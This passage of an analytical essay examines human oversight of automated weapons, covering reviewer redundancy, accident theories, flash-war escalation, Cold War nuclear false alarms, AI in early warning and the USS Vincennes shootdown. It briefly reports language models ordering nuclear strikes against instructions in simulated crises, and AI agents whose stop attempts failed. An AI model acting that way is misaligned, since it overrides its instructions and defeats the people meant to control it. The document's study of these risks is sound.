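Now suppose that 40 per cent of the wrong proposals come from a database that still lists a school as a barracks, and that both reviewers check against that database. Neither can catch these errors, but each still catches half of all errors by finding five in six of the others. Together they find 35 in 36 of the others, so expected wrong attacks fall only to about 0.67. Adding more reviewers using the same database could not bring the figure below 0.64. If the second reviewer checked a recent drone image instead, and caught half of each kind of error, the figure would be 0.4 again.

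Engineers use the term "common-mode failure" when one event defeats several safeguards that seemed independent. Scharre's example is the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, which had defences against earthquakes, flooding and loss of power. In 2011 an earthquake cut off grid power, and the tsunami that followed went over the flood walls and disabled 12 of the 13 backup generators.

Additional checks can also make people less careful. UNIDIR warns that redundancy can cause accidents, partly because more components interact in ways operators cannot see and because people take more risks when they feel protected. A reviewer who knows that a colleague will look again may give each proposal less attention, which lowers c for both. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, cites a case of false intelligence from AI during the war with Iran as a reason not to take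 much comfort from a human in the loop. A reviewer can reject false intelligence only by comparing it with another source.

### Putting numbers into the models

These models show which quantities matter and how they combine, but do not measure them. Armed forces know how many weapons a system carries and how fast it can fire, and they can estimate q in tests if the tests resemble the war. The hardest quantities to estimate are c and T, because they depend on how people respond under pressure when a system fails in a way nobody expected.

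Organisations could at least keep better records. *SecODD* (2026), a paper on software that defends computer networks, defines "intervention probability" as the chance that a qualified person overrides the system within a set time. Operators would estimate it from logs of how staff acknowledge alarms, from how often the override channel is available, and from confirmation that someone was on call. An air-defence unit could estimate it the same way. But a person can acknowledge an alarm promptly and still fail to act. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists willingness to step in, along with knowledge and skill, among the things an overseer needs.

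Other models produce numbers with little basis. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) scores human control on five criteria: a state's understanding of a system, its ability to predict the system, its ability to override it, the time available to intervene, and its ability to audit the system afterwards. The ability to override has the largest weight, 0.30, but the paper acknowledges finding no published study from which to take the relative weights. If the weighted scores are simply added up, a system that acts irreversibly before anyone can react could still get a high total from the other four criteria, even though the ability to override it would be worthless.

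Civilian experience suggests that too little time to intervene is a real problem, but it doesn't show how large the problem is in weapons. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies 695 incidents involving AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user. In 60 of them, the failure was visible, but people had no meaningful opportunity to stop the action before it took effect. In 42, an attempt to stop the agent or hand control back to a person failed. These counts cover only known incidents, so they don't show how likely an intervention is to fail.

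Even people with full access to a system can disagree widely about the likelihood of rare accidents. After the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. NASA lost Columbia fewer than 100 missions later, which Scharre takes as a sign that the engineers were closer. Scharre also warns that no straightforward formula gives the likelihood of an accident in a sufficiently complex system.

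The quantities can also change while a weapon is in service. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes a cycle in which users at first trust a new technology more than its performance warrants, and so look less for errors. Later the technology may become better than its users believe. If so, c would tend to be lowest soon after a weapon enters service, when q is probably highest.

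### Why faults arise and why they last

The formula assumes that the fault already exists. Normal accident theory, developed by the sociologist Charles Perrow, tries to explain where such faults come from. It holds that serious accidents are inevitable in complex systems that are also tightly coupled, meaning there is no slack between their parts.

Perrow's main example is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system, which shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag covered its indicator light. A pressure-relief valve then stuck open, and its indicator failed. All of this took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to discover the closed valve, and two hours and twenty minutes to discover the stuck relief valve. They had full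 authority over the plant throughout, but could not use it well because they did not understand what was happening.

The theory also predicts that reorganising will not solve the problem. Complex systems need people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tightly coupled ones need fast, centralised responses, and an organisation can hardly provide both.

High-reliability theory is more optimistic. Its supporters argue that some organisations run hazardous technology with very few accidents because they put safety first, train constantly, defer to expertise and study their near misses. They often cite the US Navy's submarine force. Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat. After losing the Thresher that year, it introduced SUBSAFE, a programme of controls on design, materials, construction and testing. In the following forty years it lost one more,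 the Scorpion, which had no SUBSAFE certification.

That record is hard for a strict version of normal accident theory to explain, but it does not refute the theory. Perrow's supporters can reply that rare accidents are still inevitable over a long enough period, which makes their claim hard to test. High-reliability theory has a similar weakness if researchers call an organisation reliable only because it has had few accidents. A fairer test compares the two theories' predictions about particular safeguards. In political scientist Scott Sagan's comparison, which UNIDIR reproduces, high-reliability theorists expect backups to make a reliable system out of unreliable parts, while normal accident theorists expect them to add hidden interactions. The two reviewers suggest that either can be right. A backup helps to the extent that it fails for different reasons from the safeguard it supports.

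Scharre and UNIDIR both doubt that the submariners' success would carry over to autonomous weapons. Scharre considers it effectively impossible to impose the submariners' standards across many services and countries, and notes that Soviet and Russian submarines have had far more accidents. UNIDIR raises the more basic objection that a careful crew can do little to prevent accidents with a weapon that operates almost entirely apart from it.

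Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, argues that both theories start too late, because they concentrate on what military organisations do with software after fielding it. By then, designers and contractors have already made most of the decisions that affect safety. Ding cites a study of military aviation mishaps that puts the share made during concept development at 70 to 90 per cent. Militaries usually buy software under the "waterfall" model, in which officials fix the requirements first and developers then design, build and test in sequence. Operators try the system near the end, when changing its basic design is slow and expensive.

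According to Ding, developing software with too little input from operators leads to accidents in three ways. Displays are confusing because few operators helped to design them. Developers miss hazards that operators would have pointed out. Some known hazards remain because it is too late to fix them. For instance, a timing error in Patriot software, which grew the longer the computer ran, contributed to the deaths of 28 American soldiers in 1991, when a battery failed to intercept an Iraqi missile. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the system for so long without a restart.

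Ding tests the theory on four cases, including the shoot-downs by the USS Vincennes and by Patriot batteries. A third case is the collision between the destroyer USS John S. McCain and an oil tanker near Singapore in August 2017, which killed ten sailors. The ship's navigation system was in a backup mode that let crew at different stations take over the steering, and they became confused about who controlled which propeller. The touch-screen controls gave them little physical feedback. The Navy had modernised the system without consulting its own human-factors experts. It surveyed crews only after the collision, and they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls.

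The McCain case counts against the claim in high-reliability theory that experienced operators make systems safer by bypassing procedures. The ship's commander had grown used to running the system in backup mode, partly because some of its automated functions were hard to understand, and this removed built-in safeguards. Other facts fit the older theories just as well. The crew were tired and poorly trained, as high-reliability theory would predict, and they were operating a complicated system in one of the world's busiest waterways, as normal accident theory would predict.

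The fourth case is a success. During the 17-day evacuation of Kabul in August 2021, the US Air Force scheduled flights with a program from Kessel Run, its in-house unit, which develops software in short cycles with constant advice from users. When the number of flights overloaded the program, the team fixed it within 12 hours while talking to its users. Ding acknowledges that this was a single mission, and that a mistake might have left an aircraft without fuel support rather than caused an attack. Continuous changes may also be unsuitable for nuclear command and control.

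The theory rests on only four cases, and the way they were chosen weakens it further. The waterfall model was normal for American military software, so it would be in the background of almost any accident, and of most systems that never had one. Showing that the model causes accidents would require comparing accident rates between similar systems developed in different ways. Still, SUBSAFE, which is usually cited as evidence for high-reliability theory, offers some indirect support because much of it governs design, construction and testing, before a crew takes over.

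Schedule pressure before fielding can also lead to accidents. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) describes how the developers of the V-22, an American tiltrotor aircraft, ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition because of schedule pressure. That condition later caused a crash that killed 19 people. More advice from pilots would not have helped much without time to run the tests, so Ding's remedy addresses only some of the problems that arise before fielding.

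The theories disagree more about causes than remedies. Better development should lower q and make faults easier to recognise. Good crews should raise c and shorten T. Perrow's pessimism is a reason to limit M and the number of identical units in service, in case the other measures fail. He also thought some systems were dangerous enough to abandon.

### When automated forces face each other

The formula also treats r as fixed, but when two automated forces face each other, each side's attacks can set off the other's, and the rate can rise without anyone deciding to raise it. Suppose a drone fires one shot by mistake, and every shot provokes an average of k shots in reply ten seconds later. If k is 0.8, the exchange dies out after a total of about five shots. If k is 1.2, the thirtieth round of replies, five minutes after the mistake, contains about 237 shots.

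For a single system, doubling the time to intervene at most doubles the harm. In this two-sided case, waiting ten minutes instead of five would raise the number of shots in a round from 237 to more than 56,000, though both sides would run out of ammunition before reaching that number. Whether k is above or below 1 therefore matters a great deal, but neither side can determine this alone because k also depends on the other side's software.

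Scharre calls this kind of escalation a "flash war", after the stock-market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones lost nearly 10 per cent of its value within minutes. American regulators traced the crash to an automated program that sold a large holding in 20 minutes instead of several hours, and to fast trading programs that reacted to the sale. Their account is disputed. Prosecutors later charged a London trader with manipulating the market, and independent researchers found several causes. But most analyses agree that automated trading at least made the crash worse.

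The comparison is useful because competitors wrote the programs without sharing their code, so nobody could have tested them together. Opposing armies are in the same position. Scharre's 2021 article adds that armies may accept the danger knowingly, since a state whose rival reacts faster will feel pressure to automate too. Its forces could then act faster than its political leaders can decide. In CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), Scharre expects drone swarms to push armed forces in this direction, and expects people to end up trusting systems they can no longer effectively supervise.

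But war differs from a stock market in several ways, and Scharre stresses that it has no regulator. After 2010, American authorities expanded the use of "circuit breakers", which halt trading when a price moves too fast. On one day in August 2015 these stopped trading more than 1,000 times. No authority can halt a battle in this way, so states would have to agree on limits themselves. Stopping is also more dangerous in war, because a ship that switches off its defences may sink, while a trader who switches off a program may lose some profit. A mistaken attack also cannot be reversed in the way that an exchange can cancel a mistaken trade.

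In other respects the comparison exaggerates the danger. Missiles take minutes to arrive and drones need time to reload, so a physical battle cannot escalate in milliseconds. Cyberattacks resemble trading more closely, and M does not limit them because malicious software copies itself. CNAS contrasts Stuxnet with the 2017 Russian worm NotPetya. Stuxnet infected computers in 150 countries in 2010, but it had safeguards that prevented collateral damage. NotPetya had no such safeguards and did $10 billion of damage as it spread beyond its Ukrainian targets.

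The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania suggests that bringing people back into such an exchange could sometimes make escalation worse by adding complexity and uncertainty. For example, a commander who joins late might mistake an automatic reply for a deliberate attack and order a larger one. But Horowitz notes that awareness of these risks could make leaders more cautious about where they use AI. He expects states that are confident they could retaliate after a nuclear attack to take fewer chances, but says the evidence for an empirical assessment does not yet exist.

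Some of the choices that affect k are made well before a crisis. Scharre distinguishes three rules for a drone that loses contact with its controllers. A "fail-safe" drone attacks only targets that people have already approved, and does not use lethal force even to defend itself. A "fail-dangerous" drone may also use limited force in self-defence. A "fail-deadly" drone may attack targets that nobody has approved. If both sides use fail-safe drones, a mistaken shot provokes no automatic reply from a drone that has lost contact. Fail-deadly drones can keep fighting after both governments want to stop, and jamming, which each side has good reason to use, would block the order to cease fire.

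## The record of nuclear false alarms

Since the early 1960s, nuclear early-warning crews have worked with fast machines and had very little time to act, so their false alarms are a long-running, real-world test of whether people can stop a fault before it does harm. Satellites detect the heat of a rocket motor, and ground radars track the missile once it rises above the horizon. Computers combine these signals and show command posts how many missiles are coming. Sunlight on a cloud or one wrong digit can look like an attack. If a country fires a ballistic missile in reply, nobody can recall it.

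NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air-defence command in Colorado, passed American warnings to the Pentagon, a reserve post in Maryland, and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators who investigated the system, describes three levels of telephone conference. Duty officers discussed unclear signals in a missile display conference. A threat assessment conference brought in senior officers, and a missile attack conference would have brought in the president, who alone could order a launch. In 1979 officers held 1,544 routine display conferences and another 78 on detections that might have threatened North America. Only four events in 1979 and 1980 led to a threat assessment conference, and none is known to have led to a missile attack conference.

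### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass Soviet attack. Software that simulated such an attack to test the computers had entered the live warning display. NORAD's commander later admitted that the exact failure could not be reproduced, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the incident to President Carter in a memo attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). NORAD's staff could not tell at once that the attack was false, since a test scenario has to look real. But SAC and the Pentagon also received some data directly from the sensors, and officers there noticed contradictions within a minute. The display showed more than 200 missiles launched from submarines, but working radars tracked no missiles and working satellites detected no launches. A threat assessment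 conference rejected the alarm less than six minutes after it began.

Whether six minutes is fast enough depends on the attack. In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) estimate that leaders have up to half an hour to decide if the missile is land-based, and effectively no time if it is fired from a nearby submarine. If the 200 submarine missiles had been real, the officers might have reached their verdict too late for a response.

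Brown wrote that no nuclear forces went on higher alert, although ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard. But Kimball (2019) writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert. Brown had better access to the facts but was also accountable for the system's performance.

In the best-known story from this period, the military aide William Odom telephoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to say that some 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. He called again to say that the number was 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from phoning the president when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The Archive dates the calls to November 1979, and Kimball dates them to 3 June 1980. The numbers seem to fit June better, when SAC's screens showed first 200 missiles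 and then 2,020. Whichever date is right, the warning reached the White House before any word of doubt, although officers at the command posts had good reason to doubt it within minutes.

In June 1980 the fault lay in the link between NORAD and the other command posts. NORAD constantly sent a filler message to confirm that the circuits were working. The message had the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty chip worth 46 cents began randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos. Staff at NORAD had no display of their outgoing messages, so they could not see that they were reporting an attack. The filler message was meant to check the system but had created a new way for it to fail, as normal accident theory would predict.

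*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), published on Pavel Podvig's website about Russian nuclear forces, reconstructs the night of 3 June minute by minute. At 2:25 a.m. SAC's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. At 2:27 SAC's duty controller, who could act without waiting for a conference, ordered bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start their engines. A minute later NORAD reported that no sensor had detected anything, and the crews soon shut the engines down. At 2:31 SAC's screen showed 2,020 land-based missiles. The Pentagon's screen stayed clear until 2:37, when it showed 200 submarine-launched missiles. It later showed 220 land-based missiles as having already landed.

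Officers told Hart and Goldwater that they had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers did not fit the pattern of a real attack, and the numbers differed between command posts. NORAD judged the information false at 2:40. Even so, the Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference at 2:49, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off. The conference ended at 2:57, 32 minutes after the first false reading.

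Hart and Goldwater accept the explanation that the duty officer called the conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. According to the reconstruction, this is far too generous, because officers who already disbelieved the data could have ended the incident much earlier. The officers had a procedure for each level of alarm, but apparently none for reporting that the display itself was unreliable.

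Three days later, NORAD ran the same equipment again to find the fault, and the false missile warnings returned. SAC sent crews to their aircraft a second time, although it had good reason to distrust the warning, and stayed on alert for 13 minutes after the conference ended. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records that this alarm did not reach the second level.

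Official reviewers disagreed about how dangerous the false alarms were. Hart and Goldwater found that the United States was in no way close to nuclear war, because people had judged the data correctly and senior leaders controlled every later step. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, reported that the false messages "nearly caused an international crisis". Both judgements can be true, because starting bomber engines is easy to reverse, but Soviet officers who saw it might have taken precautions of their own, which American officers would then have seen. When journalists asked about such a chain reaction, a US defence official could not promise that it would not happen.

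The fixes made it easier for people to check the machines. NORAD changed the filler message so that it no longer resembled an attack warning, and gave its staff a display of what they were sending. It also moved software testing to a separate $16 million facility. SAC's duty officer had been instructed to alert the crews at any sign of attack. Now, in most cases, the officer had to compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data before alerting them.

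### What Petrov decided in 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the bunker near Moscow that received data from the Soviet early-warning satellites. The computer reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) suggest in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that high clouds over a missile base in Montana had reflected sunlight into a satellite's sensors. Soviet investigators reportedly found that the software had processed the signal wrongly in difficult light.

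The satellites were meant to extend the leadership's warning time from about 15 minutes to perhaps 30. Petrov's crew checked the equipment and found no malfunction. They also looked at the satellite picture, which the computer had interpreted for them, and could not see a launch. Petrov reported to the next command post that the alarm was false. Physics Today notes that ground radars, which would have detected real missiles some minutes later, showed nothing unusual.

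Petrov later gave several reasons for his decision. He thought an attack without warning was unlikely even in a tense year, and that an American first strike would surely involve far more than five missiles. The satellite system was also new and known to raise false alarms. Only the missile count came from that night's sensors, and the rest was general knowledge that the computer did not use.

The computer appears to have alerted Petrov's superiors automatically, contrary to the popular version, which Keating repeats, in which Petrov chose not to alert them. According to *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025), the alarm probably went through the entire chain of command to the General Staff without human action. Petrov decided what assessment to send after it.

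His superiors would still have had several decisions to make. The command posts of the early-warning army and the Air Defence Forces would have assessed the alarm. If the General Staff had accepted it, its duty officer would have set up a call between the political and military leaders, probably including the General Secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. Those leaders could then have issued at most a "preliminary command". In peacetime the launch systems were physically unable to carry out a launch order until they received this command. The General Staff would then have waited for confirmation, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, before the leaders decided whether to fire.

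Podvig therefore thinks that writers have exaggerated the danger, and that someone would probably have recognised the false alarm in any case. PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020) goes further, arguing that Petrov's duty was only to report the signal, while others checked it. That essay is openly polemical and relies heavily on correspondence with one retired general. Nobody knows what the higher command posts would have done if Petrov had confirmed the attack. His report at least gave them a correct assessment while they were still waiting for radar data.

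Lesser-known Soviet cases suggest that such scepticism was common. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran the live computer in training mode for a visiting Party official, without telling higher headquarters. The training data showed a missile attack from China, and the alarm reached the General Staff. The early-warning army cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the supposed impact. In the mid-1970s, a malfunction sent about thirty missile-force command posts an order to go on combat alert. Staff at all but one recognised the order as a mistake.

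### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

The false alarm of 25 January 1995 involved no equipment failure. Scientists in northern Norway launched a Black Brant XII research rocket, and a Russian radar on the Kola peninsula detected it. The rocket was much larger than earlier ones from that site, and the radar crew thought its flight resembled that of an American submarine-launched Trident missile, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022). Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice apparently never reached the crew.

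Dramatic accounts of the incident, several of which Russia Matters has collected, say that President Boris Yeltsin had the "nuclear suitcase" open and only minutes to decide. Yeltsin said the next day that he had used the terminal to speak to military leaders, but Podvig doubts it. No well-informed source without a stake in the story has confirmed it, and some evidence suggests that aides showed Yeltsin how the terminal worked only after the incident.

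The alarm ended when the military identified the rocket as harmless. Russia has never officially disclosed the details, as PONARS Eurasia's *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch* notes, so it is unclear what second source the officers checked. Even if the leaders conferred, standard procedure would have allowed them at most to issue the preliminary command, and there is no account of them doing so.

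### Perimeter and the people in the bunker

Soviet leaders could risk waiting for explosions only if someone could still order retaliation afterwards. Perimeter, often called the "Dead Hand", helped provide that ability. Its command missiles would fly over the country and transmit launch orders directly to the silos, bypassing every headquarters in between.

According to Podvig, a reserve command post could issue the launch order only after the leaders had issued the preliminary command. The post then had to confirm that nuclear explosions had occurred and that it had lost contact with both the political leadership and the General Staff's central command post.

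It is unknown how much freedom the people in that post had. The National Security Archive's older account describes a semi-automatic system in which a few officers in a deep bunker could launch the command missiles, and reports that the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair was uneasy about so much automation. Podvig cites Soviet documents that discuss a fully automatic mode, which the leadership would have switched on during a crisis and disclosed to the adversary to deter a strike on Moscow. The idea did not win enough support, and the system never operated that way, so someone in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation before launching.

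Despite its bad reputation, Perimeter made it safer for Soviet leaders to wait out a doubtful alarm. The danger was that its last step would have given full authority to a few officers who were cut off from everyone else and had very little information.

### How likely an alarm is to be real

Petrov's first reason, that an attack was unlikely to begin with, is a matter of arithmetic. Let *a* be the chance of a real attack on a given day, *d* the chance that the system detects one, and *f* the daily chance of a false alarm. The probability that an alarm is real is then:

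d × a / (d × a + f × (1 − a))

Suppose the system detects 99 per cent of attacks and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm each day. If the daily chance of attack is 1 in a million, only about 0.1 per cent of alarms are real. If a crisis raises that chance to 1 in 1,000, about 50 per cent of alarms are real, although the equipment has not changed. The table adds a second sensor that is just as reliable and whose errors are unrelated to those of the first.

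| Daily chance of attack | One sensor raises an alarm | Second sensor agrees | Second sensor shows nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 50% | 0.001% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 99.9% | 1% |

In calm times, an attack is unlikely enough that an officer can safely doubt a single alarm before checking anything. In a crisis, the officer has to rely almost entirely on a second sensor to recognize a false alarm. During the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, the second source was working and showed nothing, which would have been strong evidence against an attack even in a crisis.

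NORAD's rules weakened this check when tension was high. Barrett and colleagues' *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) quotes Blair's finding that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and that any two were enough for a high-confidence warning. If intelligence already pointed to war, one false sensor reading could be enough to produce such a warning. During a crisis, NORAD would also have counted an unexplained sensor failure as a sign of attack, because saboteurs might have caused it.

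It is reasonable for leaders to give weight to intelligence, since the formula also accounts for the daily chance of attack, *a*. But leaders have to estimate *a*, and frightened people may estimate it badly. Suppose the chance of a false alarm is 1 in 1,000 a day. If leaders believe the chance of attack is also 1 in 1,000 when it is really 1 in a million, they will think an alarm is as likely to be real as false when it is almost certainly false. A longer crisis also makes a false alarm more likely. American forces spent 30 days on raised alert during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and at the same daily rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in that period is about 3 per cent.

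In the autumn of 1979, Odom objected to a new option in the American war plan for launching missiles while an attack was still on its way. Odom wrote in a memo that warning systems were "just not good enough" (National Security Archive, 2019). Russian doctrine now mentions a similar option. Since 2020 it has allowed nuclear use on "reliable data" that ballistic missiles are attacking, and in 2024 the government extended this to massive air attacks. Podvig thinks this may be partly meant to keep adversaries uncertain, and that the basic procedures have probably not changed. However, a real move to launch on warning would make every false alarm more dangerous.

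### Estimates of the yearly risk

Barrett and colleagues estimated the yearly probability of an inadvertent nuclear war between the United States and Russia, one that starts with a launch on a false warning. They built a fault tree, a diagram of the events that would have to occur together, such as a false alarm, its promotion to the highest level and a decision to launch. They assumed that alarms occur at random, with an average rate based on public American counts from 1977 to 1983. They ran the model many times with different values for each uncertain input. The median result was about 0.9 per cent a year, with a 90 per cent interval from 0.02 to 7 per cent.

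Over an 85-year lifetime, the bottom of that range means a risk below 2 per cent, the median about 54 per cent, and the top near certainty. Hellman, who advocates this kind of analysis, argues that even estimates accurate to within one or two factors of ten are useful, because they can distinguish a negligible risk from an unacceptable one. This interval covers more than two factors of ten, so it is too wide to make that distinction.

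The main reason is that nobody can measure how leaders would behave. The model treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely for the chance that they would launch on a convincing false alarm in a crisis. For calm periods, it has one case, the Norwegian rocket, which it counts as an alarm that reached the top leadership and did not lead to a launch. This lowers the average assumed chance of launch from one half to one third. If Podvig is right about Yeltsin's terminal, the case may not count as such an alarm. Removing it would raise the assumed chance of launch but presumably also lower the estimated number of such alarms, so the overall effect is unclear.

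The model also treats Soviet and Russian procedures as roughly equivalent to American ones. Podvig's account of Soviet leaders who would wait for explosions before launching suggests that this overstates the Soviet contribution to the risk during the Cold War. The overstatement may be smaller today if Russia would now follow its stated doctrine.

Decades without a nuclear war do little to narrow the range of risk estimates. The model assumes that the warning systems have worked in much the same way since about 1975. The chance of getting through the 37 years from then until its publication without an inadvertent war would be 99 per cent at the lowest estimate, 72 per cent at the median and 7 per cent at the highest. The absence of war is therefore evidence against the highest estimates but barely helps to distinguish the lowest from the median. The record also includes only alarms that people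 survived, since a false alarm that led to a large nuclear war might have left nobody to study it.

Those files have large gaps as well. Before June 1980, NORAD kept no record of false messages caused by its own equipment, though its spokesmen guessed that there were two or three a year. The public learned only in 2012 of an earlier alarm on 28 May 1980, when SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds. There are almost no documents on the Soviet side, so historians depend on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. Podvig is still fairly confident that the most serious incidents are known. He may be right about the Soviet Union, but Blair wrote that American warning failures continued after 1980, and much less is publicly known about them.

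### Human control of launch and AI in early warning

In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Congress adopted a similar principle as a statement of policy in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, which says that AI should not compromise the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. The principle matters in practice because language models have ordered nuclear strikes against instructions in simulated crises.

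The United Nations General Assembly has also adopted Resolution 79/239, on military AI in general, by 165 votes to two, according to Garcia (2026) in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*. In December 2025 it adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control. Neither these resolutions nor the statement by the two presidents binds states. In 2026 Garcia found no universal rules on military AI and no penalties for states that ignore the voluntary ones. Nearly everyone agrees on keeping a human in the loop for nuclear use, Keating wrote that October, but there is no means of enforcing the principle.

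These commitments would not have prevented any of the four alarms, because in each case people already held the authority to launch. The problem was the information they received. A state can keep its commitment on launch decisions and still let AI determine what information its leaders see.

There is a reasonable case for using AI to check missile warnings. Software could compare NORAD's message with the raw sensor data in less than a second, whereas in June 1980 people took minutes and then hesitated. It could also match a radar track with a launch notice that a clerk had failed to pass on. Forden and colleagues note that Russia had gathered more than 15 years of data on natural phenomena that resemble missiles, and a classifier could learn from such examples. Ruling out false alarms sooner would leave leaders more time to assess doubtful warnings.

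Garcia takes the opposite view and expects AI in early warning to make false alarms more likely and to shorten the time for human judgement. Systems trained on data behave unpredictably in situations their training data does not cover, and nobody has data from a real nuclear attack. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* adds that a polished assessment from an AI system would be harder to doubt than the random twos were, and that phoning NORAD would not help if nobody there knew how the software had reached its conclusion.

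Better performance would also change how people respond to alarms. Podvig lists the poor reliability of Soviet warning systems among the things that kept people safe, because operators expected errors. Suppose AI cut the daily chance of a false alarm from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. Crews would face one about every 27 years, so most would never see one in their careers. In a crisis with a 1 in 1,000 daily chance of attack, an alarm would be about 91 per cent likely to be real, up from 50 per cent, so a false one would be much harder to reject.

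AI is probably safest as an extra check that can cast doubt on an alarm but cannot raise one or replace the sensor displays. Even then, operators would have to remember that it can miss a false alarm. The officers of 1979 and 1980 caught the errors because they could check NORAD's processed warning against data from the satellites and radars. An AI system that merged everything into a single display would remove that second source.

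## Official inquiries into automated missile and gun accidents

Air-defence crews often have less time than the officers who rejected the nuclear false alarms, who had a few minutes and a second set of sensors. The crews often have only one display, and some have fired on the wrong aircraft. Military investigators have examined several of these accidents in detail. The weapons were automated, but there is no sign that any used machine learning.

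### The USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner near the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system linked a powerful radar to computers that could track many aircraft at once, and it recorded the tracks on tape. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's team compared these recordings, second by second, with what the crew remembered for the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

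The crew of the Vincennes had reason to be nervous. A year earlier an Iraqi jet had mistakenly hit another American ship, the USS Stark, killing 37 sailors, and captains now had instructions not to wait for the first shot. Intelligence reports warned of an attack over the Fourth of July weekend. Iran had just moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield also used by airliners. At 10:13 local time the Vincennes opened fire on Iranian gunboats. Four minutes later Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas 27 minutes late and flew towards the ship.

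Aegis detected the Airbus at once, 47 nautical miles away, and a sailor labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy". The Airbus transmitted a civilian identification code until the missiles hit. The sailor in charge of identification checked the airline timetable, but no departure was due at that time. He had selected the aircraft on his console as it left the airfield, without realising that the zone from which his equipment received identification codes would not move with it. The zone stayed over Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds, and the equipment probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground there. It received a code that the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s. The code appeared only once, and Aegis never attached it to the Airbus, but the sailor announced an F-14 and a colleague added that label to the large screen in front of the captain.

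At about 10:21 the crew of the Vincennes told the task force commander that they would fire at 20 nautical miles unless the aircraft turned away. The commander agreed but told them to warn it first. One officer called out that it might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain, Will Rogers, raised a hand in acknowledgement. On the frigate USS Sides, some 18 miles away, two of the crew had recognised a regular pilgrim flight, and their captain judged the aircraft harmless. There is no sign that this judgement reached the Vincennes. The radio warnings failed too, as they did not make clear which aircraft they were for, and the airline pilot, busy with the climb, was probably not listening to the distress frequency.

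Rogers held fire when the Airbus was 20 miles away, although his air-warfare adviser had asked to shoot. The Airbus took about a minute and a half to fly the next ten miles. The ranges and altitudes Rogers heard were correct until it was about 15 miles away. Then a petty officer began reporting, and eventually shouting, that it was descending, although the tapes show it climbing steadily through 12,000 feet. The adviser passed the report on without checking his own console, which would have shown the altitude rising. Rogers decided to fire twenty to thirty seconds after the first report of a descent. The first of two missiles hit the Airbus at 13,500 feet.

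The investigators never fully explained the false reports of a descent. The large screens could not show altitude, so the crew had to read it from a small display among other figures. Fogarty thought the petty officer might have confused altitude with range. At 12 miles the two numbers were almost the same, but range was falling and altitude was rising. Navy medical staff suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person unconsciously makes new data fit a story they already believe. Several of the crew recalled an altitude of about 7,800 feet when the ship fired, but on the tapes the aircraft reached that height 33 seconds after the first missile hit, as it fell into the sea.

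The Vincennes was under approval control, because nothing could fire until the captain turned a key. The ship attacked one target by mistake, and nobody stopped the attack. It ended when the target fell, and 25 minutes later the crew was still reporting that they had shot down an F-14.

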